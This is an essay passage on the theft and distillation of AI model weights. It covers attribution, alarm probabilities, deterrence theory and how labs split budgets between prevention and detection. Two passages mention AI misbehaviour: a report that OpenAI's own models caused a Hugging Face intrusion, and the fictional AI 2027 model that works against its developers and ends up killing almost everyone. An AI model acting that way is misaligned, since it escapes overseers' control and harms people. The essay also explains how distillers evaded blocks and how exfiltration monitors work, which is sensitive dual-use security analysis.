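| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Models' written reasoning and training data, and Claude Code | Not reported |
| StepFun | Reasoning and coding abilities | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |

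The agencies also allege that the firms hid their requests by spreading them over many accounts and cloud services, sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and using a grey market of relays called "transfer stations". If a lab blocked one route, the requests reportedly switched automatically to another.

This is much more specific than a general complaint about Chinese copying. But the accounts in The Next Web and in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* do not explain how the agencies tied particular traffic to particular firms, which an outsider would most need to check. The agencies may have good evidence that they cannot publish.

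Some earlier evidence supports the accusation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February, citing fraudulent accounts and technical traces. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people "allegedly affiliated" with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. But these reports may not be independent of the advisory, because the agencies could have relied on the companies' data. The American labs also compete with the firms they accuse.

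### Awareness, sponsorship and the wording of an accusation

The agencies were most cautious about the Chinese state's role. They wrote that the firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered anything. CyberScoop describes the practice as tacitly encouraged, but not directed, by Beijing.

American agencies use stronger words when they think the evidence supports them. In August 2025 CISA and its partners called a group of hackers "state-sponsored", based on investigations in several countries. In August 2026 the NSA (2026) called the hacking group QTFY "China-linked". The difference in wording suggests that the agencies grade their claims about a government's role separately from their claims about who did the hacking.

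The wording may reflect politics as well as evidence. Shepard (2026) noted in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that the advisory came weeks before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Rid and Buchanan argue that political stakes always shape attribution at the strategic level. A reader who sees only the published phrase cannot tell how much of the caution is due to weak evidence and how much to diplomacy.

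How certain a lab needs to be also depends on what it plans to do. The agencies recommended that labs subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never know why. A lab can alter its answers on much weaker evidence than a government would need to impose sanctions, which makes mistakes more likely.

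### How the firms and China replied

None of the six firms immediately answered Shepard's requests for comment, and The Next Web received no response either. DeepSeek had replied to an earlier accusation by saying that its V3 model used naturally occurring data from the web and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. This denial covers only intentional use, and a company could collect ChatGPT answers by accident because the web contains many of them. DeepSeek also didn't address Claude, Gemini or Grok in its reply.

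The Chinese government answered more fully. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reported that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears". The commerce ministry called the accusation baseless and said distillation is a normal technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*.

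The ministry had taken a similar line when American officials accused Moonshot earlier in the year. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States* notes that the ministry denied any distillation by Chinese companies while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. Those positions are hard to reconcile. The claim that distillation is widespread defends the practice, but gives no reason to think that these six firms did not do it.

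The firms' training records could settle much of the dispute. If those records contain long runs of answers that also appear in an American lab's logs, the lab could match the two and see which accounts requested the answers. OpenAI searched its records after the Hugging Face intrusion and published what it found. The six firms have little reason to do the same, and American investigators have no obvious way to force them to.

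## What goes wrong when a response rests on a mistaken belief about a theft?

Labs and governments often have to respond to a suspected theft before they know whether it happened or who did it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) distinguishes three mistakes a defender can make: missing an attack, perceiving one that never happened (a false alarm), and blaming the wrong attacker.

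### The bad decisions that follow

| Mistake | What a lab may do | What a government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed theft | Slow down for safety work, relying on a lead it has already lost | Underestimate a rival |
| False alarm | Rush its next model, or dismiss an innocent employee | Retaliate for something that never happened |
| Wrong culprit | Dismiss an innocent employee while the thief keeps working there | Punish the wrong state |

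Baliga and colleagues give real examples of all three from other kinds of hacking. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs, and European security researchers eventually found the worm. A lab that misses a theft could likewise attribute a rival's sudden progress to talent.

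In 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. This was a false alarm, because the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack. Labs that stage thefts to test their monitoring risk the same kind of false alarm, so whoever receives an alarm needs a quick way to find out whether a test is under way.

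In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, it discovered that someone was taking sensitive data from its military networks through Abu Dhabi. Investigators initially blamed Iraq, and the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The Hugging Face intrusion could have led to a similar mistake. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, there were days of speculation about an "external AI agent" before OpenAI said that its own models were responsible.

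### What one alarm is worth

How much to trust an alarm depends on how common thefts are as well as how good the monitoring is. Suppose a lab has a 5 percent chance of a theft in any year. Its monitoring catches 80 percent of thefts and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of years without a theft.

In 10,000 such years, there would be 500 thefts and 400 true alarms. The other 9,500 years would produce 95 false alarms, so 400 of the 495 alarms, or 81 percent, would be true. If the false-alarm rate were 10 percent, there would be 950 false alarms, and only 30 percent of all alarms would be true.

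The table shows how likely an alarm is to be true for other chances of theft.

| Yearly chance of a theft | 1% false-alarm rate | 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 7% |
| 5% | 81% | 30% |
| 20% | 95% | 67% |

Nobody knows which row describes a real lab. Dean reports that a poll of security professionals for the forecast found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. That suggests thefts aren't extremely rare, but it doesn't give a yearly figure for any one lab.

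The same arithmetic applies to a year without an alarm. With the 5 percent chance of theft and the 1 percent false-alarm rate, the chance that the lab has missed a theft is about 1 percent. If its monitoring caught only 20 percent of thefts, the chance would be about 4 percent, barely below the original 5 percent. A lab with weak monitoring therefore has little reason to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that it still has its lead.

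### How a second check helps

Before doing anything drastic, the lab can look for separate evidence. Suppose a second check confirms 80 percent of real thefts and wrongly confirms 5 percent of false alarms. Starting from a 5 percent chance of theft, the probability that a theft happened changes like this:

| False-alarm rate of the first monitor | After the alarm | If the check confirms it | If the check finds nothing |
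|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 99% | 47% |
| 10% | 30% | 87% | 8% |

The check is most useful to the lab with the noisier monitor, because it turns a probable false alarm into either a serious case or a minor one. For the lab with the better monitor, a negative result still leaves an even chance that the theft was real, so that lab should keep investigating.

As with clues about a culprit, this works only if the two checks don't fail for the same reason. If half of all false alarms come from faulty traffic records, and the second check relies on the same records and always makes the same mistake, a confirmation raises the probability only from 30 to 39 percent.

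A dispute over distillation shows how much the source of each piece of evidence matters. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very capable open model. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's model Fable (The Insider, *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

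Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had meanwhile found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This check didn't rely on the government's unpublished information, but it was fairly weak evidence because a model can also learn to do this from Claude's answers on the web.

According to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, Anthropic later reported from its own account records that Moonshot had used 5,380 fake accounts and, in one case, had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its users' prompts to Claude models. This evidence makes it much more likely that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, as Anthropic says it did. But most of those prompts went to Opus, a different model from Fable, so the records don't settle the original accusation.

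Even a correct accusation can lead to a bad policy. The Trump administration was reportedly considering sanctions on companies that distil American models, but Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* pointed out that nobody knew how much of the ability of Moonshot's K3 came from distillation and how much from the company's own ingenuity. If distillation contributed little, stopping it would hardly slow Moonshot down. Similarly, a government that credits all of a rival's progress to one theft of weights may not expect the rival's next model to be good too.

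### How sure to be before acting

Whether a response is worth taking depends on how much it helps if the theft is real and how much harm it does if it isn't. Call the benefit B, the harm C and the probability of a theft p. Acting is better than waiting when

p > C / (B + C)

If interrupting a service for an hour would prevent a loss 100 times as large as the one the interruption causes, the lab should do it whenever the chance of theft is above 1 percent. If a response would do three times as much harm when there was no theft as it would do good when there was one, the lab needs to be more than 75 percent sure that a theft occurred.

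| Probability of a theft | Responses that make sense | Cost if there was no theft |
|---|---|---|
| A few percent | Save the logs, ask whether a test is running, start a second check | Some staff time |
| About 30% | Tighten the egress limit, replace encryption keys, briefly cut the suspicious connection | Slower research and some lost service |
| About 80% | Warn the government privately, suspend a suspect's access on full pay, ask a court to freeze accounts | Damaged trust, which the lab may be able to repair |
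| Close to certain, about the culprit too | Dismiss the suspect, accuse a state publicly, impose sanctions | Lasting harm to an innocent person or country |

How confident a lab should be before it acts is a rough judgment that depends on urgency. While a suspected copy is still in progress, a lab may have to cut the connection at a 5 percent chance of theft, because the thief could finish before a second check does. Once the thief has the whole model, the lab loses less by waiting for better evidence.

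The last row needs more evidence than the others because it combines two uncertain beliefs. Suppose the lab is 81 percent sure that a theft happened and, if it did, 80 percent sure that a particular engineer was responsible. The engineer is then 65 percent likely to be guilty. A lab that dismissed people on evidence like this would dismiss an innocent person about one time in three.

Changing the pace of research is hard to fit into the table because the lab can't get lost time back, and because speeding up and slowing down are both risky. A lab that wants to slow down for safety could ask whether its plan would still be acceptable if a rival already had its model. If so, a missed theft would do less damage to the plan. A lab tempted to race after an alarm can close the thief's route immediately and wait for a second check before dropping any safety work.

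### Why suspicion of one state emboldens the others

Governments hope that the threat of punishment will discourage theft, and mistakes about the culprit weaken that threat. Baliga and colleagues model this as a game between one defender and several possible attackers:

1. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it.
2. The defender sees a clue, which may point to someone, be ambiguous or show nothing unusual.
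3. The defender works out how likely each attacker is to be guilty and retaliates against any who seem guilty enough.

The cost of being punished counts as 1, and x is what the attacker would gain from the attack on the same scale. An attack is worthwhile when

x > Σ (π_attack − π_none) × r

The sum runs over all possible clues. For each clue, π_attack is the chance that it appears after this attacker strikes, π_none is the chance that it appears when nobody does, and r is the chance that the defender then punishes this attacker. The right-hand side is therefore how much attacking raises the attacker's risk of punishment. An attacker who might be punished even without attacking has less reason to hold back.

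One state's attacks can also make a defender less likely to blame another state. Suppose a clue is twice as likely to appear after an attack by state B as after one by state A, and there are no false alarms. If both attack equally often, a defender who finds the clue should be 67 percent sure that B did it. If A starts attacking three times as often as B, the defender should be only 40 percent sure. A defender who needs to be 60 percent sure will no longer punish B, so B can attack more freely even though it has become no better at hiding.

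This doesn't spiral endlessly, because suspicion of each attacker depends on how often it attacks relative to the others. If they all attack twice as often, none of them looks less guilty. The model always has exactly one equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own.

Attackers can also frame a state that is already likely to be suspected. American officials say Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. The model predicts that attackers will prefer to imitate aggressive states whose attacks are easy to recognise, because a clue pointing to such a state is especially convincing.

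China is an obvious state to imitate when stealing American technology. In an earlier essay, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) imagine the theft of plans for a new fighter jet in an intrusion that seems to come from China but may not. The United States faced this problem with Titan Rain, a series of intrusions that experts suspected were the work of the Chinese government. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* notes that the culprits could also have been rogue Chinese civilians or another country disguising its tracks.

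If the United States assumed that China was behind every theft of model weights, other thieves would have less to fear. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* makes a similar argument about hacking in general, that focusing only on China and Russia tempts other adversaries to be more aggressive.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

In the model, four kinds of improvement always discourage attacks, or at least never encourage them:

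- detecting more attacks, if the defender always identifies the culprits in the newly detected ones correctly;
- reducing false alarms;
- detecting more attacks of every kind without changing how well the clues identify the attacker;
- no longer detecting attacks that the defender can't attribute well enough to punish.

Detecting an attack without being able to attribute it can weaken deterrence, because it makes similar clues less reliable when someone else attacks. But a lab that detects a theft can still close the route the thief used and warn likely victims, even if it never learns who was responsible. The effect on deterrence is therefore a poor reason to ignore thefts that are hard to attribute.

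Two other improvements can make attacks more common. One is detecting more attacks while becoming worse at telling the attackers apart. In a hypothetical example, Iran defends itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked.

| Attacker | No clue | Clue 1 | Clue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
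| Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At first, Israel takes 80 percent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes half. When Iran sees clue 1, it is 76 percent sure that Israel attacked. Clue 2 appears only when Saudi Arabia attacked, so Iran retaliates after either clue. Then Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but some of those attacks now produce clue 2. Iran can no longer be sure enough who attacked to retaliate after clue 2, so Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. As a result, Iran is only 62 percent sure that Israel attacked when it sees clue 1. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack whenever they can.

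A lab could run into a version of this problem if it installed a monitor that caught many more leaks but couldn't tell a hacker from an employee. Better access records would help prevent this.

The other risky improvement adds certainty where the defender already had enough evidence to retaliate. Suppose the United States sometimes punishes North Korea when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers. It then discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, but finds it in just a quarter of their attacks. When the code is missing, an apparent attack now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States punishes less often. In the paper's example, the chance that North Korea attacks rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

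Forensic watermarks could have the same effect. Once a lab marks all its copies, a suspicious foreign model without the mark looks more innocent, even though a thief may have removed the mark. The extra evidence also makes punishment more accurate, so the defender may still benefit overall.

In the model, the option of a mild punishment can also weaken deterrence, because a government may use it in doubtful cases where it would otherwise have imposed a strong one. This is a reason to be cautious about token sanctions, but not about cutting a connection or replacing keys, which protect the lab without punishing anyone.

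A defender does better if it can commit to its responses in advance, but promising to hit back harder every time isn't the best commitment. In one example, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time, whether the clue is ambiguous or clear. With the best commitment, it never retaliates after an ambiguous clue and retaliates three-quarters of the time after a clear one, which deters more attacks.

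### How well the model fits stolen weights

The model fits the theft of weights in several ways. Many states and companies might want frontier AI, the clues to who stole it are often ambiguous, and punishing the wrong suspect does harm. The model describes governments better than labs, since a lab has few ways to punish a foreign state.

Some of its assumptions are harder to accept:

- **Punishment can outweigh the gain.** In the model, nothing deters an attacker whose gain is larger than the cost of certain punishment. A state that believed a stolen model would decide a military contest might be in that position, and better attribution wouldn't change its mind.
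- **The defender wants to retaliate once it knows the culprit.** A real government may prefer to protect a summit or a trade deal, and a thief may count on that.
- **Attackers don't care what other attackers do.** Stolen weights are worth less to a thief if a rival has them too. On the other hand, a state that thinks its rival already has the model may feel more pressure to steal it.
- **Attackers know how good the defender's detection is.** The results need only approximate knowledge, but a paper led by Edwards (2017) points out that countries have an incentive to overstate how well they can attribute attacks. Thieves may therefore not believe a true claim.
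- **The defender decides once, after one clue.** Evidence of a theft of weights may arrive over several years, so a government may have to revise an accusation after it has acted on it.

Advances in AI could also change how easy it is to identify the thief. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI may improve attribution by analysing large amounts of complex information. AI may also make attribution harder if many attackers use similar tools or imitate each other's style.

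The same basic effect could occur inside a lab. If a security team concentrates on employees with ties to one country, a spy without such ties becomes less likely to be caught.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario of rapid AI progress in which a theft of weights has large political consequences. It is detailed enough to show which decisions depend on what the victim believes, though it is not evidence that such a theft will happen.

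In the story, Chinese intelligence plans to steal a model from OpenBrain, a fictional American lab. It expects to succeed perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten security. China's leaders therefore have to decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one.

China waits, then steals a model called Agent-2 in February 2027. Spies with an insider's credentials take small pieces of it from about 25 servers at once and finish in under two hours. An AI system that monitors traffic detects the transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House. The government sends military and intelligence staff to help protect the company. The President also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, China's leading lab, but they do little immediate damage. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

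OpenBrain later has to get security clearances for its staff. Some non-Americans, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers lose their roles or jobs, but one spy, who is not a Chinese national, remains.

In his security forecast for the scenario, Dean expects the government to learn of the theft within a month, which is slower than in the main story. The copy would be complete either way, but OpenBrain develops a better model, Agent-3, in March, and a month's delay might have given China a chance to steal that one too. In the forecast, OpenBrain responds to the theft by raising the protection of its weights to level 4, and a government-backed effort to reach level 5 takes about 12 months.

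If nobody had noticed the theft, these changes would probably have come later. The Americans might also have misjudged their lead. DeepCent was about six months behind before the theft, and in October 2027 OpenBrain's oversight committee believes DeepCent is two months behind. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, a newer model that seems to be working against its developers. It votes 6–4 to race ahead in one of the story's endings and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

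A committee that didn't know about the theft might have thought OpenBrain had a longer lead and found it easier to slow down. That would have been the right choice despite the mistaken belief, because *AI 2027* ends with AI killing almost everyone if the committee races. In the other ending, OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down. The President then merges the computing power of five other American companies into the project, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. A government that still believed OpenBrain had a long lead might have done this too late.

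A false alarm in February would have led the United States to attack DeepCent over a theft that never happened, and China would have had good reason to see the attack as unprovoked. Both sides might still have sent forces towards Taiwan. The committee, fearing that China had a stolen model, could have chosen to race when its real lead left time to slow down.

The Americans could also have blamed Russia, which tries to steal the same model in the story and fails. They would then have retaliated against a country with no notable project to build such AI, while DeepCent used Agent-2 undisturbed. American officials would have had no more reason to revise their estimate of China than if they had missed the theft. But OpenBrain could still have closed the route the thieves used.

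## Is detection worth paying for when prevention may fail?

A lab with a fixed security budget must divide it between keeping thieves out and detecting those who get in. If reliable prevention were affordable, the lab would have little need for detection, but people who work on AI security disagree about whether it is.

### Greenblatt and jbash on state-proof security

Ryan Greenblatt and a commenter called jbash argued about this online while discussing a plan for managing advanced AI. Greenblatt thought the plan paid too little attention to security. He wanted the weights to have SL5 protection by the time AI makes AI research ten times faster. Soon afterwards, he wanted the same level of protection for research secrets and against unauthorised use of models inside the company. Labs were not on track for this, so he expected a scramble.

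jbash, who used to work in formal security, replied that nothing is fully state-proof. Greenblatt then gave a more exact target: if the theft were among China's three highest-priority cyberattacks of the year, it would still have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years. jbash did not think anyone could reasonably expect that for a file in use. In jbash's view, RAND's measures leave out many standard spying techniques, and nobody would adopt them anyway because of the isolation and supply-chain requirements. jbash had often told organisations what a high level of security required, only to see them refuse, install something much weaker and treat it as equivalent.

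Another participant asked whether it would be better to focus on limiting the harm after a theft. jbash leaned that way, because security strict enough to work would practically shut a lab down and let a less careful competitor take its place. But jbash was not hopeful about this either, since labs would first have to accept that their defences will probably fail.

Even if a lab met Greenblatt's target, a top-priority operation would still have a 10 to 20 percent chance of succeeding within two years, so detection has some value whichever side is right. The disagreement matters more for estimating how much protection a lab can still gain from additional spending on prevention.

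RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) partly answers jbash. It sets out a design for SL5 data centres that run trained models, and concludes that developers can build them now with proven technology. The design uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. But these centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and very restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The report therefore does little to resolve jbash's doubt about ordinary commercial services.

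RAND's 2024 study, which defined SL5, gives little guidance on how to divide a security budget between prevention and detection. It lists many preventive measures but leaves out planning for the harm after a theft, which it acknowledges is important. The long list is therefore no evidence that prevention deserves the whole budget.

### Brundage's case against fatalism

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, concedes much of the pessimists' argument in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He agrees that attackers need to succeed only once, have many ways in and can spend heavily. The Stuxnet worm reportedly cost around a billion dollars. He also expects it to be too costly to protect most research secrets, which fit in a person's head.

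Weights are a better target for protection because they are large and few people need direct access to them. Most of a lab's own researchers can use a model through a narrow interface without moving the file. Brundage thinks that good hardware and software could make stealing a model much more expensive than training an equivalent one. The essay cites nuclear weapons and the private keys that underpin secure websites as evidence that strong security is possible. Some of those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and their owners routinely keep them safe.

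The keys are the closer comparison because they are in regular use. But a key is small enough to stay inside one guarded device, while a frontier model may run on thousands of servers.

The F-35 fighter is a less encouraging precedent. According to the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone, and China still stole many of the plans by targeting some of the less secure companies among the many involved. Plans that many contractors need are more like research secrets than like weights, which supports Brundage's advice to concentrate on weights. However, a lab that places copies of its model with several cloud companies takes on some of the same risk, since thieves can target the less secure ones.

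Brundage's picture of success also includes a good deal of detection. Several people would have to approve any transfer of the weights, equipment at both ends of each cable would restrict what can pass, and anything unusual would trigger a careful review. Well-funded testers would repeatedly try to break in.

### A simple model of the choice

The expected loss from theft can be written as

expected loss = P × L × (1 − D × r)

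where P is the chance of a theft during the model's useful life and L is the loss if nobody notices it. D is the chance of detecting the theft in time to do something useful, and r is the share of the loss that detection then saves. Prevention lowers P, and better monitoring raises D.

The table starts from P = 0.3, L = 100 and D = 0.5. All the numbers are illustrative, not estimates for a real lab.

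| What the lab does | Expected loss if r = 0.4 | Expected loss if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 24 | 28.5 |
| Cuts P to 0.25 | 20 | 23.75 |
| Raises D to 0.9 | 19.2 | 27.3 |
| Both | 16 | 22.75 |

If detection saves 40 percent of the loss, better monitoring is slightly more valuable than better prevention. If it saves only 10 percent, better prevention is about four times as valuable. The two are equally valuable when detection saves about 35 percent.

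This comparison assumes that both improvements cost the same. With r at 0.1, monitoring would still be the better purchase if it cost less than a quarter as much as the extra prevention.

The value of detection also depends on how good prevention is. With r at 0.4, raising D from 0.5 to 0.9 saves 4.8 when the chance of theft is 30 percent, but only 0.8 when it is 5 percent. A lab that is unlikely to keep out a top state therefore has the most to gain from monitoring, if the monitoring works against that state.

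### A stolen copy cannot be recalled

The most obvious objection to paying for detection is that r is small. We estimated earlier that, for a model 12 months ahead of free ones, even a perfect response after 122 days would save only 44 percent of the value. An r of 0.4 for a single stolen model is therefore optimistic unless the lab interrupts the copying.

Even if detecting a theft saves little of the stolen model's value, it can protect later models, which the thief may be able to steal by the same route. Suppose a thief would otherwise take three models in a row, each worth 100. If the lab notices the first theft, saves 10 percent of that model's value and closes the route for good, it saves 10 + 100 + 100, or 210 out of 300. The fraction of value saved, r, is then 0.7 for the series, compared with 0.1 for the first model alone.

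But closing one route may not keep the thief out. Banerjee suggests that thieves might have only "one chance", because labs would tighten security after a theft, but would not be surprised if thieves had many. If the thief had a 50 percent chance of finding another way to steal each of the two later models, detection would save 110 out of 300, or 37 percent. That is barely above the level at which monitoring beats prevention in the table. Much of the case for detection depends on whether a lab that discovers a theft can fix what went wrong.

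Knowing about a theft also has benefits that the formula leaves out, such as helping a government judge how long a lead it has. These benefits are hard to quantify, and the knowledge can do more harm than good if it leads a lab to race. Banerjee assumes that if a thief offered a stolen model to the public, the company would release its own best model and outcompete the thief. That would protect the company's revenue, but the company could end up releasing a model before finishing its safety tests.

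### A state may never be noticed or punished

Another objection is that D is low for the attackers who matter most. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that Chinese state-backed hackers have stayed inside critical American networks for months or years without being noticed. A government can also use a stolen model entirely indoors, whereas after the theft of the F-35 plans, China had to fly its similar-looking fighter where others could see it.

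Punishment may not discourage such a thief either. Andrew Lohn told a US congressional commission that the Chinese Communist Party seems to see hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology. According to Lohn (2026), China also buys data from vendors, intercepts data in transit and collects more through its position in markets such as drones. A country with this many options can respond to better monitoring at one lab by switching methods, for example to recruiting an employee or distilling the model.

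But detection can hinder a thief even if nobody will punish the theft. An intelligence service that has spent a year getting into a lab does not want to be detected and lose its access, so it has reason to copy slowly even if its government fears no sanctions. If the model becomes obsolete before the copy is complete, monitoring has in effect prevented the theft, so it can lower P as well as raise D.

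The effect does not have to be large. With r at 0.1, raising D to 0.9 leaves an expected loss of 27.3, compared with 23.75 for the extra prevention. Monitoring would match the extra prevention if it also discouraged or stopped about 13 percent of thefts, lowering P from 0.30 to 0.26. With r at 0.4, monitoring that lowered P to 0.28 would reduce the expected loss from 19.2 to 17.9.

Nobody has measured how many thefts monitoring discourages, and it could even encourage them. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, some improvements in detection make attacks more common because they make it harder to tell who was responsible. A lab should probably decide whether to buy monitoring based on how well it would work against a thief who isn't deterred, and treat any deterrence as a bonus.

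### Alarms cost time and money

Monitoring requires computers and staff, and its cost depends heavily on the method. A cryptographic proof can show that a server ran a model correctly, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites proving times of hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models of Llama 2's size. At 100 seconds per token, proving one 500-token answer would take about 14 hours.

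Rerunning a sample of answers takes far less computing. The paper considers a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, or 500 million answers of about two kilobytes each. If the service used 10,000 servers and the lab checked 250 answers a day from each, it would check 0.5 percent of all answers. Checking an answer takes at most a third of the computing needed to write it, so this would add less than 0.2 percent to the service's total computing.

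People are the larger expense. The monitor designed by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues has at most a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm while its calibration remains valid. A lab with a separate monitor on each of 10,000 servers should therefore expect at most 100 false alarms per calibration. If it recalibrated every month and each alarm took two working days to investigate, the work would occupy at most about 11 people full time.

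The cost of false alarms belongs in the model too:

total cost = P × L × (1 − D × r) + (number of false alarms × cost of each)

When r is 0.4, monitoring beats prevention by 0.8. If L = 100 represents a loss of $10 billion, that margin is $80 million. Employing 11 investigators at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $3.3 million a year, which would not change the result. But a false alarm could wipe out the whole margin if it led a lab to shut down its service for days or drop safety work to race. The danger of a bad response is therefore a much more serious objection to detection than the cost of staff. A lab that buys better monitors should also pay for a second check and a plan for what to do at each level of confidence.

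### Planning for theft may excuse weak prevention

A lab with good monitoring might become careless about preventing theft, or use the monitoring to justify delaying harder security measures. In the model, even a small resulting increase in the chance of theft can cancel the benefit of better detection. With r at 0.4, the benefit of raising D to 0.9 disappears if the chance of theft rises from 30 to 37.5 percent. With r at 0.1, a rise from 30 to 31.3 percent is enough.

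Delay is a particular problem because some forms of prevention take years to prepare. The draft standard for SL5 starts with buildings and hardware for this reason, and Thiergart warned in 2025 that labs were not on track even to have the option of deploying SL5. IAPS adds that designing security into a data centre is simpler and cheaper than adding it afterwards. A lab can often install a new monitor on existing servers, but it cannot easily rebuild a completed site. If money is short, this is a reason to pay for prevention with a construction deadline before more advanced detection.

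Supporters of detection can reply that monitoring often exposes weak prevention. Managers find it hard to ignore a staged theft that succeeds, while a lab that never looks for intruders can go on assuming that its defences work. In jbash's experience, the opposite failure is more common: organisations refuse to admit that their defences might not hold. Organisations that plan for theft acknowledge that possibility explicitly.

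Neither side has data on how labs behave after they improve their monitoring. A board could guard against complacency by approving the detection and prevention budgets separately and not counting better detection towards a required level of protection.

### Tools that serve both aims

Much of the choice between prevention and detection disappears when a lab looks at actual tools, because many do both jobs.

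| Tool | What it does for prevention | What it does for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | Slows or blocks the copy | Makes unusual transfers easier to see |
| Approval by a second person | Stops a lone insider without a good reason | Makes access without a request suspicious |
| Inference verification | Limits how fast a thief can hide data in answers | Flags altered answers |
| Staged thefts | Find weaknesses to fix | Measure what the monitors miss |
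| Central logs | Little directly | Record what happened and who had access |
| Decoy files | Little, unless thieves fear them | Raise an alarm when someone opens them |
| Forensic watermark | Little, unless thieves fear it | Shows which copy leaked |
| Data diode | Blocks traffic in one direction | Little |

Some of these tools also have uses outside security. *Verifying LLM Inference* points out that the records and repeat runs that expose tampering also expose ordinary bugs, and that both jobs use nearly identical equipment. Logs also help engineers find out why a service failed. If a logging system costs $10 million and the engineers would have spent $8 million on one anyway, detecting theft adds only $2 million. Charging the full $10 million to detection would make it look five times as expensive as it is.

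Most tools that only detect theft are cheap. Brown and colleagues preferred the forensic watermark, which they called "both effective and cheap", to a "moving target" defence, which repeatedly changes the system an intruder has entered to make the weights harder to find. A lab loses almost nothing by adding the watermark, even if it never needs it. However, Brown and colleagues did not test the watermark against deliberate removal.

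NVIDIA's security researchers, who recommend decoy files, call detection "similarly critical" to prevention. That is a reason to have both, but not necessarily to spend the same amount on each. A lab could add watermarks, decoys and longer log storage for a small fraction of the cost of an isolated data centre.

### What labs spend

No leading lab appears to publish its security budget or the share that goes to detection, so outsiders cannot work out what it costs to cut the chance of theft by five percentage points or to raise the chance of detection by 40 points.

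The public figures are only indirect evidence. IAPS reports that companies building AI data centres in the United States increased their spending on physical assets by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024, and planned to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. One percent of $200 billion is $2 billion, twice the budget RAND assigns to a top-priority state operation. That might not be enough, but it suggests that money is not the main obstacle.

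Brundage thinks the main drawback of security controls is slower work. If fewer people can reach the weights, some researchers will find it harder to contribute, and if a lab divides its research into compartments, fewer people will look at each problem. In early 2025, Brundage thought that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A lab whose controls halved its speed for a year would lose six months of progress, and so would lose the lead it was trying to protect.

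Detection has an advantage that the model does not include. A watermark or an extra copy of the logs hardly slows a researcher down, whereas losing direct access to the weights can. A lab whose staff will not tolerate more restrictions may still be able to add monitoring, though monitoring employees also reduces trust.

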